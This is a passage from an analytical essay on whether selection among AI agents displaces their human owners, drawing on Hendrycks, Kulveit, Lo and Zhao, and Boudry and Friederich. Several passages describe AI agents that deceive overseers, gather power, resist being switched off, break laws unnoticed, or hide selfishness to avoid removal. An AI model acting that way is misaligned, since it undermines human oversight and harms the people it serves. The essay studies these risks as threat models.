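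*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) starts from the idea that no instruction covers every situation. A living owner can fill the gaps by watching the agent and correcting it. This stops when the owner dies, but the market continues to reward some kinds of behaviour and punish others. If nobody else maintains the agent, Hu and Fangting expect it to drift as new models replace old ones and its memory grows, until it goes beyond its instructions and does whatever pays for its own operation. But even an agent that never drifted would keep following an instruction that its owner would have withdrawn.

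Their future standard for inheriting agents is fictional, but some of the technology exists. Agents on Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents.

### Who can still intervene

The obvious objection is that the dead have no power. Judges can rewrite a trust, heirs can sue, and legislators can forbid an arrangement altogether. The law also currently keeps people in charge. Murphy notes that most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks, to serve as trustees. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) similarly explains that an AI system cannot administer an estate in Ontario because it does not count as a person. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would also need identifiable human owners, so after an owner's death a living person would have to take over and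 could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

An obedient agent does not necessarily make a mandate permanent, but whether a particular mandate can be ended depends on whether someone knows about it, has the right to challenge it and wants to. Murphy describes how a company could get around the ban on AI trustees by serving as trustee itself, with a human manager who is contractually bound to follow the AI's directions. Family Wealth Report warns about trusts whose terms remove the duty of good faith, limit the trustee's liability to wilful misconduct and withhold information from beneficiaries. If an AI system makes such a trust's investments, the beneficiaries may have no practical way to object and may not even know that the trust exists. On a public blockchain, there may be nobody to whom a court can give an order. Hu and Fangting recall that stopping one faulty program,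 The DAO, required a disputed change to an entire network in 2016.

Whether anyone intervenes also depends on motive. Pulitzer's adult heirs all supported the sale because the paper was using up their inheritance. Adler's fleet makes money and trades within the law, so neither creditors nor regulators have an obvious reason to stop it. Beneficiaries would, because the agents reinvest everything and pay them nothing. If the trust has no beneficiaries, the remaining safeguard is a time limit on all mandates, profitable or not. *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (Catanzaro, 2024) argues on these grounds for reconsidering the repeal of the rule against perpetuities, because the reformers who weakened it did not foresee machines that could keep acting on a dead person's intentions.

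## How AI configurations are copied, changed and replaced

Dawkins held that a successful replicator copies accurately (fidelity), produces many copies (fecundity) and lasts a long time (longevity). Owners' strategies do badly on all three, because a parent passes on a small part of an attitude to a few heirs about once every thirty years. An AI configuration does far better on fidelity and fecundity, but its longevity is less certain because owners keep replacing the models their agents run on.

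### Exact copies in any number

A configuration consists of files, which computers can copy exactly. To check a copy, a program usually compares its checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, with the original's. The computer copies the file again until the checksums match, which makes it almost certain that the files are identical. Adler's ten-thousandth agent can therefore start from the same weights and prompt as the first, even if it is a copy of a copy. Identical agents may still act differently, because models usually generate text partly at random and each agent receives different news and prices. These differences are lost when an agent stops, unless something saves them.

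Starting another copy of an AI agent requires no new training. If the model is already running on a server, a program can start one more agent within seconds by sending the prompt again. Chips and money limit how many agents an owner can run. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents working on this problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, and about 10,000 of these agents were in the group that found the proof. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, or at most about $650 for each agent in the group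 that found the proof, for 88 hours of work. OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different, but nearly all the money in such a run pays for the agents' work, not for copying them. An owner who wants twice as many agents needs twice the computing power but hardly any more time, whereas a human successor takes years to train.

A stored configuration can outlast any owner if somebody keeps the files and a machine that can run them. A fleet of running agents is more fragile. In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao point out that agents with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, so five thousand identical copies offer little protection against a fault they share. Owners also replace models that still work. OpenAI, for example, switched its agents to a further-trained version of its model during an effort that took less than a week. An owner who rents a model over the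 internet has to switch when the provider withdraws it.

### Where new variants come from

If copying is exact, differences between agents must come from something else, and the easiest way to create them is to edit the prompt. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) notes that an agent can redesign itself by changing its prompts, its tools or the program code around the model, without changing any weights. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. These changes made copies of one model differ from each other within days.

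Memory also makes copies diverge. If one of Adler's agents saves a note about a broker's hidden fees and new agents load the note, they inherit what that agent learned while running. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life *Lamarckian*, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Gilestro (2026) observes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that biologists rejected this idea, but that a file of weights makes such inheritance trivial.

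Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, changes the model's weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes the resulting child model as inheriting its parent's knowledge selectively, depending on the new task. The child also keeps traces of the parent that are unrelated to that task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) found that a child model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples, and used this to reconstruct family trees of models without examining their weights.

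Developers can also train a new model on text or images that an older one produced. This kind of copying loses information because the new model is trained on only a sample of the older model's output, which may not reflect its rarer abilities. Gilestro shows that the simplest version of this process is mathematically the same as genetic drift, in which variants disappear by chance even though nothing is wrong with them. In one experiment, an image generator had learned to draw thirty kinds of handwritten digit, and each later generator learned only from its predecessor's drawings. Only one kind was left within fifteen generations. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of the training data in every generation, all thirty kinds survived.

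Merging combines several parent models into one, usually by averaging their weights. Gilestro merged three specialists, each trained on one type of puzzle, and the merged model answered 65 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the best specialist. But repeated merging can make models worse. In another experiment, three lines of models each learned a new skill every generation for six generations. Lines that never merged reached 80 per cent, while lines that merged with one another in every generation fell to 27 per cent. Lines that merged with their own stored ancestors from three generations earlier reached 66 per cent. Gilestro compares these ancestors to a seed bank, from which a plant population can recover an earlier generation. An owner can likewise bring back a retired configuration as long as its files exist.

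Replacing the base model is the most drastic change. Every weight changes at once, while the prompt, tools and memory may stay the same. Adler's mandate would keep exactly the same wording, but a different model would interpret it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Developers often record which model they started from, and these links form family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. To check how closely models resemble their sources, the study treated the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, task and languages, as a rough equivalent of DNA.

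Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but the licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 steps from parent to child, and the task changed in 23 per cent. The changes tended to go in particular directions. For example, multilingual models had English-only children, and children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'. Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", although genetic drift has no direction.

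If the changes were random, two children of the same parent would differ from each other more than either differed from the parent, because each would have changed in its own way. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike than parent and child, so the children must often have changed in the same way. Selection could cause this, but so could developers making the same edits for the same reasons, even if every model had equally many descendants. Selection also requires successful models to leave more descendants, as *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and the Hugging Face figures on inheritance don't test whether they do. The figures also describe labels rather than behaviour, and they omit any ancestry that developers didn't record.

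The licences show that a model can spread without its maker's instructions. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Yet when the licence changed between a Gemma model and one derived from it, the new licence was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those restrictions on use. Adler's mandate is less likely to be lost because it is in the prompt, but a rival who wanted only the trading skill could leave it out.

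### Fidelity per year

Percentages per copying step are a poor guide to how long a strategy lasts, because an AI configuration may be copied many times in one human generation. Suppose boldness has a correlation of 0.3 between parent and child, slightly more than the surveys of risk attitudes suggest, and a generation lasts 30 years. If a fraction *r* of the correlation remains after each year, then *r*^30 = 0.3, so the family keeps *r* = 0.3^(1/30), or about 96 per cent, a year.

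If Adler's fleet moves to a new model every year, each upgrade must preserve more than 96 per cent of its boldness for that boldness to outlast the family's. To measure this in the same way, one would record how bold each of many different trading agents is compared with the rest, upgrade them all and calculate the correlation between their boldness before and after.

| | Kept each year | Left after 30 years | Left after 90 years |
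|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's trait, correlation 0.3 per generation | 96% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Configuration, 99% kept at each yearly upgrade | 99% | 74% | 40% |
| Configuration, 90% kept at each yearly upgrade | 90% | 4% | 0.008% |
| Configuration that never changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A configuration that keeps 90 per cent of its strategy each year preserves it much less well than a family does, even though computers copy the configuration perfectly. An owner who upgrades more often needs to keep more of the strategy each time to match the family, about 99.7 per cent for monthly upgrades.

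The calculation assumes that losses compound independently, with each upgrade removing the same fraction of what is left, but they may not. A family can't test an heir against a great-grandparent, but an owner can compare every new version with the stored original, instead of with last year's version, and adjust the prompt until the two behave alike. Small errors then don't add up.

Short mandates that leave little to interpretation are the parts of a configuration most likely to survive model upgrades. An instruction to reinvest everything can stay unchanged through many upgrades, and almost any capable model would carry it out in the same way. But a habit that came from the old model's weights, such as selling early when prices become erratic, could disappear at the first upgrade.

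### How much loss selection can repair

The table leaves out selection, which can make up for some of what upgrades lose. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error selection can offset in 1971, while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have preserved information. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) gives the derivation. Suppose the original copies itself at rate *A*, a fraction *Q* of its copies are accurate, and altered versions copy themselves at a lower rate *a*. Accurate copies of the original then appear at rate *QA*, and the original persists only if *QA* is greater than *a*. *Q* must therefore exceed 1 divided by the original's relative advantage, *A*/*a*. This limit is called the *error threshold*. The model ignores the rare cases in which an altered version changes back.

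Suppose Adler's agents upgrade separately once a year, and some lose the instruction to reinvest everything and start reinvesting half, as Brandt's do. Agents with the instruction double in number every year, while those without it grow by half. This gives the instruction an advantage of 2/1.5, or 4/3, so it survives only if more than three quarters of upgrades preserve it. If 90 per cent do, the share of agents with the instruction settles at (2 × 0.9 − 1.5)/(2 − 1.5), which is 60 per cent. Without the advantage, that share would fall to 0.008 per cent after ninety years. If only 70 per cent of upgrades preserve the instruction, it dies out despite its advantage.

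Selection can do this only if some agents keep the instruction when others lose it. If Adler's trustees update the whole fleet to a single new version that lacks the instruction, no working agent will have it, and it can return only from a stored copy.

Long messages are harder to preserve than short ones. If each of *L* parts has a chance *μ* of being miscopied, the whole message is copied correctly with probability *Q* = (1 − *μ*)^*L*. The original can then be preserved only if it has at most about ln(*A*/*a*)/*μ* parts, where *A*/*a* is its copying rate relative to that of its mutants. Szilágyi and colleagues consider an error rate of 1 per cent per letter realistic for molecules that copy themselves without efficient enzymes. At that rate, a molecule that copies itself 2.7 times as fast as its mutants can maintain about 100 letters. With Adler's smaller advantage of 4/3 and the same error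 rate at each upgrade, a mandate could have up to 28 separate instructions. Ordinary file copying makes too few errors to approach the limit. The limit matters when a step rewrites the content, such as when an agent summarises its memory or a developer retrains the model.

### Perfect copies and large leaps

Copying could also be too accurate to allow evolution. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* mentions this possibility but dismisses it as not a practical issue in biology. It might be an issue for AI, because selection needs variation and perfect copying produces none.

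*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a version of a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher for populations that reproduce in steps. Without mutation, the average growth factor rises at each step by its variance divided by its average. If Adler's and Brandt's fleets are the same size, their yearly growth factors of 2 and 1.5 have an average of 1.75 and a variance of 0.0625, so the average rises by about 0.036 in the following year. As Adler's agents take over, the variance shrinks towards zero and the average stops rising. Selection among exact copies can therefore spread the best configuration already present but can't produce a better one. It still determines which existing mandates and strategies prevail, and edits, memories and new models keep adding configurations to select from.

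Boudry and Friederich's objection that designers improve AI in large leaps concerns these additions. If a successor has little in common with its source, the source's success is weak evidence that the successor will do well. Harris models this mathematically, replacing small random mutations with a branching tree on which each AI system designs successors that may be very unlike it, while humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Average success need not rise in this model, because the line declines forever if every system designs a slightly worse one.

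The outcome changes if each system also has some minimum chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Harris proves that if success has an upper limit, the population's average success approaches the highest level that any design on the tree can reach. Locked copies preserve a good design even if all its redesigned descendants are worse, and the best locked lines eventually outgrow everything else. Large leaps and exact copying can work quite well together, because leaps supply new variants and exact copying keeps the successful ones, even though each looks like a reason to doubt that AI can evolve.

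The proof assumes that a locked copy stays as successful as it was at the start. But in a market, a trading method may stop working once rivals know about it, and a locked copy would keep using it. The proof also does not imply that selection creates complicated designs, which still come from the designers.

### Three speeds of adaptation

How fast a population adjusts to change depends on where its new variants come from. In their paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao model a population whose members choose between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and members who chose the other leave no offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run if the share of members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. Then one action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One member in 10,000 already chooses that action at the new best rate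 of 60 per cent, and everyone else still chooses it 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the growth lost through outdated behaviour has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial level.

Under *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour never changes within a line of descent, so the better-adapted line has to outgrow the rest, which takes about 145 generations. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the other members also learn. They close a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement, which reduces the time to 22 generations. Under *agent-directed* evolution, the agents also search before they learn, generating a variant of their behaviour that closes a random part of the gap, up to half. The population then needs 6.2 generations, or 3.9 if the agents generate ten variants each time and keep the best.

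Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the better-adapted line starts out so rare. When it is very rare, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so if no agent starts with the better behaviour, it never appears through selection. The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If learning closed less than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, it would be slower in the long run than selection alone. The model also overstates how well searching agents do, since every variant they try moves in the right direction.

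Selection among agents is weaker when the agents can learn and search. As a poorly adapted line improves, it grows almost as fast as its competitor, so little of the difference that selection acts on remains. If Brandt's agents learn to trade as well as Adler's, Brandt's fleet can catch up in skill without any of its agents being replaced. Rapid change in a population of AI agents is therefore not, by itself, evidence of strong selection.

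Learning and search also need a way to recognise improvements. Lo and Zhao show that if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only brings the agents to that behaviour sooner. Selection by real results can still correct the population if some line has kept the better behaviour, but the correction is slow when the two behaviours produce similar results. For example, if Adler's fleet judged new versions by one quarter's profit, it could quickly become very good at making quarterly profits. If that made it slightly worse at surviving a crash, many years might pass before the losses gave a more cautious fleet the advantage.

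## The argument that selection moves from owners to obedient agents

Computers copy configurations faster and more exactly than owners pass on their strategies, but that alone does not make agents the things that competition selects. An argument for that conclusion needs several more steps:

1. Obedient configurations still differ, because instructions leave much open.
2. Some of these differences affect how many copies a configuration leaves.
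3. Configurations copy and replace one another faster than owners come and go or change what they want.
4. Owners' choices do not cancel the effect.
5. Therefore the traits of configurations, and not the goals of owners, come to explain what prevails.

With faithful copying, the first two premises satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which is enough for weak displacement. The argument concludes that displacement is strong, which also depends on how fast configurations turn over and how owners respond. The premise about owners' choices is the most disputed. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, because everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls them, and Harris expects humans to decide, at least at first, which lines of AI get computing power.

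### Three works that come close

Companies that compete through AI agents have a reason to give them loose rules. In a scenario by Hendrycks, each company gives its agents an open-ended goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and some side-constraints, which are limits on how to pursue it. One company writes "never break the law", and a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents usually behave alike, but the second can also break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice, so it generally does better. Companies with less capable designs then copy more capable ones.

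So far, every agent follows its company's instructions, including the one that breaks the law unnoticed. But the two agents differ because one company has fewer scruples than the other, so competition is selecting among owners at least as much as among agents. It would select among agents if a scrupulous company adopted the winning design because of its results and didn't notice the looser rule inside it.

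Hendrycks then turns to agents that do not obey. The most successful of them deceive their overseers, gather power and persuade people not to switch them off, and they are the main reason Hendrycks expects humans to lose control. The AI is obedient again in a passage on people who rely on it so heavily that they lose the ability to run their own affairs, although it only did what they asked. Hendrycks also uses partly obedient agents to explain how a correctly specified goal can still fail. AI agents with good instructions could end up like fishers, who each gain by catching more although none of them wants the fish to run out. These agents are only partly obedient because Hendrycks also says there that subagents have an interest in preserving themselves, which an obedient subagent would not have.

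Kulveit and colleagues mainly consider AI systems that obey their instructions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most economic activity consists of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, economies, cultures and states will depend less on people, and the whole system can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions. A few passages also allow for AI systems that in effect own themselves.

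Natural selection plays only a minor part in this account. One claim is that decision-makers who resist handing work to AI will lose their place to others who don't, which is again selection among owners, for their willingness to delegate. Selection also appears in the discussion of culture, where Kulveit and colleagues describe a trait that spread without any owner wanting it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a volatile and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers picked up the story, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The trait did pass between rivals' models, but a chatbot that turns on its users is not obedient, and companies now usually adjust their public models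 to keep the character out.

The third work, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025), assumes obedience throughout. Everyone would have a personal AI representative that shares their aims. Companies and states would have representatives too, and whoever paid for more computing power would have a stronger one. At present, someone who sues a large company faces other humans and may outwit them. A cheap AI model would probably lose to the best one available running at full power. A reply to the forum post *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* describes an even more lopsided contest, between one person with GPT-4 and a government that runs tens of thousands of copies of a later model.

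Companies would also gain more than individuals from the change. A company's thinking is spread over many employees, who misunderstand each other and hold up decisions, whereas AI agents working for one company could share information and plans smoothly. AI agents representing millions of people with different aims would find it harder to act together. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but expects people to need a state that works to protect their influence.

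If Kulveit is right, power moves from individuals to companies and states. But companies and states are also owners, and it still matters a great deal which of them an agent works for. The essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that obedience preserves the balance of power between owners, but it does not show that agents displace owners.

### Two funds and one percentage

Suppose Clarke and Diaz each give an obedient AI agent $1 million to invest, and both agents earn 10 per cent a year. Clarke's agent reinvests 95 per cent of its returns and pays the rest to Clarke's family, so its fund grows by 9.5 per cent a year. Diaz's agent reinvests half, so its fund grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years Clarke's fund holds $93.5 million and Diaz's holds $11.5 million, which gives Clarke's agent about 89 per cent of their combined wealth. If both agents spend their funds on computing power for more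 copies, Clarke's agent will have the same share of the copies.

Both agents invest equally well, so the whole gap comes from what the families receive and spend. Over the 50 years, Diaz's family receives $10.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for Clarke's. The yearly payments to Clarke's family do not overtake those to Diaz's until the fifty-sixth year.

Whether competition selected the owner, the mandate or the agent depends on where the 95 per cent came from. If Clarke chose it because Clarke is patient, while Diaz prefers to enjoy the money, competition favoured a patient owner and the agents only carried out their owners' choices. In that case, Clarke's fund would still have won if the two owners had swapped agents at the start and each set their own percentage.

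But perhaps both owners gave the same instruction, to invest for their family's long-term benefit, and neither named a figure. Clarke's agent saved nearly everything, while Diaz's also paid the family a regular income. Both are reasonable readings of the instruction, so both agents obeyed. Swapping the agents would now reverse the result, and the owners' goals cannot explain it because they are the same. Competition has selected the configuration, as the first two premises describe.

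The figure might also have come from a template that Clarke copied from the internet without reading it closely. In that case the mandate is what spreads, and it would have done as well with Diaz's model or with a third owner.

All three histories end with the same 89 per cent. The more an owner's instructions leave undecided, the more of the result is due to whatever decides the rest.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how much can depend on such gaps. Its original prompt told each agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a numeric answer. It didn't mention showing the working, checking it or keeping it short. Over 15,000 turns, the agents always submitted an answer, so none disobeyed that instruction. But in the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is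 mandatory". In the market that fined wrong answers, they included "Double-check your calculations".

Accuracy fell along with length in the token market, so an owner who wanted correct sums but asked only for answers would have ended up with obedient agents that got most of the sums wrong. This result supports the first two premises well, but the simulation cannot test the fourth because it included no owner.

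Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution has a mathematical model that resembles the two funds. Each AI *instance*, which they define as a fixed amount of computing power, either puts all its resources into making more instances or uses a fraction of those resources to provide a service to people. They call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. These labels describe what an instance does with its resources, whatever its objectives, so an agent that reinvests everything because its owner told it to counts as self-directed.

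Suppose that serving people uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, that shared failures are rare and that people treat helpful systems no better than others. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao take as about one human generation, a lineage that always serves people has shrunk to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, of its former size relative to one that never does. Its work makes people richer and better able to support AI, but this gives it no advantage because competing lineages share the benefit without serving people. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI, which is how most owners would influence the outcome.

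### Fast copying and slow selection

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. Lo and Zhao put the present number at 25 to 120 per human generation. The estimates differ so much because Hendrycks imagines AI systems that edit their own code many times an hour, while Lo and Zhao count a generation as one full cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. Prompts can already change at roughly the faster pace, but the weights of a large model mostly cannot.

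Selection can be slow even over many generations. A better type that starts at a fraction *z* of its rival's size needs on average at least ln(1/*z*)/*s* generations to catch up, where *s* is its growth advantage per generation. When the advantage is small, this takes a long time. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases with 50 AI generations to each human one, starting from populations that human control had made more helpful than selection alone would. The median time for a population to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, so owners would have changed many times before selection among the agents finished.

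The shift between the two funds is also slow. Clarke's growth advantage is ln(1.095/1.05), or about 0.042 a year. If Clarke's fund started with a hundredth of Diaz's money, it would need about 110 years to draw level. Quick copying would not shorten this, because the agent can only pay for as many copies as its returns allow. People also have time to intervene. If Clarke's heir started paying out half the returns after 30 years, the fund's share would stay at 78 per cent. The figure of 89 per cent assumes that nobody changes either mandate for 50 years, so the example is not evidence that configurations change faster than owners do.

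Selection is much faster when agents fail often and replacements cost little. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, about two of the twenty agents went bankrupt each round, and accuracy collapsed within 25 rounds, or less than a month if each round took a day. The third premise is therefore plausible for traits that determine within days whether an agent stays in use, such as running costs. It is much less plausible for traits that take effect through the slow growth of capital.

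### Bacteria, antibodies and their hosts

Even if configurations turn over much faster than owners, selection among the agents could leave selection among the owners intact. Natural selection still acts on people even though it also acts on the bacteria in their guts. Those bacteria vary and inherit traits, and some strains outgrow others. Bacteria that divide once a day go through almost 11,000 generations in 30 years, far more than Lo and Zhao's estimate for AI.

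B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, are an even closer counterpart to an owner's fleet. When they respond to an infection, they divide rapidly and their antibody genes mutate at a high rate. The cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply, and the others mostly die. This is selection in Lewontin's sense, and over a few weeks it produces better antibodies than the person was born with. But the improved cells die with the body, and none of their mutations reach the eggs or sperm. The body also sets the conditions under which B cells multiply, so the ones that do are usually those that help it survive.

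Gut bacteria are less tightly bound to their host. Many pass from mother to child or between people who live together, so their lines can outlast any one person. Hendrycks uses them as an example of delegation, in which people leave part of their digestion to bacteria that get food and shelter in return. But if antibiotics kill some of the bacteria, others may multiply out of control and cause diarrhoea. So the bacteria can harm their host without displacing it as a unit of selection.

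A fast reproducer can escape this arrangement only if its lines survive the host's death, it has a way to reach new hosts, and it can spread whether or not the host thrives. AI configurations can meet all three conditions. Their files outlast their owners, anyone with access can copy them, and Adler's fleet grows without making a living person better off.

Even this is not enough for strong displacement. The germs in a deadly epidemic multiply at their victims' expense and outlive them by spreading to new ones. But some people resist the disease better than others, and those differences decide who lives, so an epidemic can strengthen selection among hosts. A rapidly spreading configuration could likewise strengthen selection among owners. If some owners notice that it harms them and drop it while others do not, the difference between careful and careless owners matters more than before. Agents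 displace owners in the strong sense only if no owner can hold them back or all owners are equally good at it.

### Whose success is it?

One might object that every copy of an obedient agent still pursues its owner's goal. When Clarke's agents multiply, more money and machines are used for what Clarke wanted, so it seems odd to say that Clarke has lost to them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the economic version. If AI systems own nothing and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. To stay competitive, these owners can tell their agents to make as much money as possible and never check on them. Competition rewards owners for delegating work but gives them no reason to hand over their property. In the worst case, they could sit out the competition in a bunker and afterwards take control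 of whatever their agents had accumulated. Most people might lose their influence this way, but a few would keep a great deal. The notes' guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The objection is right about living owners who can still spend the money. It also shows that the argument's conclusion could be true and fairly harmless. If a thousand owners all want to provide for their grandchildren, and their agents all do so, some more efficiently than others, the shared goal can't explain why some agents spread and others vanish. The explanation lies in the agents' configurations, but whichever configuration wins still provides for some owner's grandchildren.

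However, an agent copies an instruction, and that may capture only part of the goal. Clarke wanted a prosperous family, but the agents follow a rule to reinvest 95 per cent, and under that rule the family received less than half as much in 50 years as Diaz's did. If the heirs can now withdraw the $93.5 million, the fund has achieved Clarke's goal after a long delay. If the mandate forbids them to withdraw the capital, the fund can keep growing without ever achieving that goal.

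The owner in the bunker has a similar problem. An owner who comes out and starts spending falls behind those who stay in, so whoever wants the largest share always has a reason to wait another year. Some goals are easier to postpone than others. Someone who wants a monument can let the money grow for a century first, but someone who wants to feed people who are hungry now cannot. Even if every agent carries its owner's goal perfectly, competition shifts resources towards goals that can be postponed. This is still selection among owners' goals, even though few owners would have chosen the outcome, so it contradicts the conclusion that those goals no longer explain what prevails.

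*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the other side, using a scenario in which AI systems are not fully obedient. Owners gain an advantage by using AI systems that spend some of their resources on their own aims, and people gradually come to accept this. Those who object either lose economic share, because they use less AI and start fewer companies, or change their views to fit what they do. The AI systems gain ground because owners who tolerate this behavior do better than owners who don't.

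## Domestication as a model of AI bred by human choices

The argument that agents displace their owners fails if the owners choose which agents multiply. Crops and farm animals meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have long been the ones who largely decide which of them reproduce. If the same is true of AI agents, selection does occur among them, but it still serves their owners.

### Selection with and without a plan

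Sheep breeders in Moravia had a term for artificial selection by 1812, according to Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*. Darwin's contribution was to distinguish selection with a plan from selection without one. A breeder who practises *methodical selection* has a goal, such as a pigeon with a wider tail, and breeds from the birds that come closest to it. People practise *unconscious selection* when they keep and breed from the animals they value most, without meaning to change the breed. Traits that nobody was looking for can then spread along with the valued ones. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues describe unconscious selection as Darwin's link between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild, where nobody chooses.

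In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin describes two owners, Buckley and Burgess, who had each kept Leicester sheep for more than fifty years, starting from the same breeder's stock. Neither had brought in other sheep, yet their flocks had come to look like two different varieties, which neither man had wanted or expected.

Owners of AI agents often select in the same way. Suppose Adler and Brandt start with the same configuration, try small changes to the prompt, and keep whichever agents they find more useful. After some years their configurations could differ as much as the two flocks did, because the owners' tastes differed in ways neither had noticed. This counts against strong displacement, since differences between owners would still explain which configurations prevail. But the owners would have influenced the result without controlling it, and both might dislike what they ended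 up with.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. *What do we owe feral animals?* describes feral animals as descended from domestic ones but living in the wild and reproducing without direct or intentional human oversight.

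After Adler's death, Adler's fleet is nearly feral. The agents follow Adler's instructions exactly, but no living person decides when they buy computing power for more copies. Obedience is therefore not the same as domestication. A dog that ignores every command is still domesticated if its owner decides whether it has puppies.

### Why breeding need not make AI selfish

Hendrycks argued that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions but reject the inference. The conditions do not specify who or what determines which individuals reproduce. In the wild, animals that protect themselves and secure food usually leave more offspring. But dog breeders often kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people, so aggression that might help a wolf can prevent a dog from reproducing.

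On this view, people select current AI much as they selected dogs. Developers decide which models to improve, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Developers also have reason to drop a model that deceives people or seeks power. A selfish model might hide its selfishness to avoid being dropped, but Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the model is already selfish, which selection was supposed to explain.

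They also warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous, because breeders decide which traits spread and may want terrible ones. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill more effectively while keeping full control of their reproduction.

The same reasoning limits what the idea of a selfish replicator can explain. Boudry and Friederich think it is technically correct but gratuitous to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears, because people's liking for floppy ears already explains why the genes spread. The replicator's point of view is more helpful when people copy something without thinking about it, such as a superstition, or Clarke's reinvestment rule if it came from a template.

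The domestication argument doesn't specify which human does the choosing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) summarises the domesticated outcome as AI that serves humanity or, at least, whoever owns the machine. But most dog owners did not breed their dogs, and most owners of AI agents did not train the model. A developer may have trained it, and another company may have written the prompt. If Clarke's agent outgrows Diaz's because a developer made it frugal, the result is explained by the developer's choice rather than either owner's.

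Breeders also compete with one another, which may produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers prefer safe airlines and regulators enforce standards. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that regulators can list the ways a reactor fails much more easily than the ways a general-purpose AI system might, and that engineers understand reactors better. Owners may also have less information than airline passengers, who hear about crashes and can choose another airline. The beneficiaries of an AI-run trust, for example, may see only an annual statement.

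### What people breed AI for

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast the breeder scenario, in which humans control which systems get copied, with the ecosystem scenario, in which that control erodes. They warn in the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Digital organisms in the computer world Tierra are one example.

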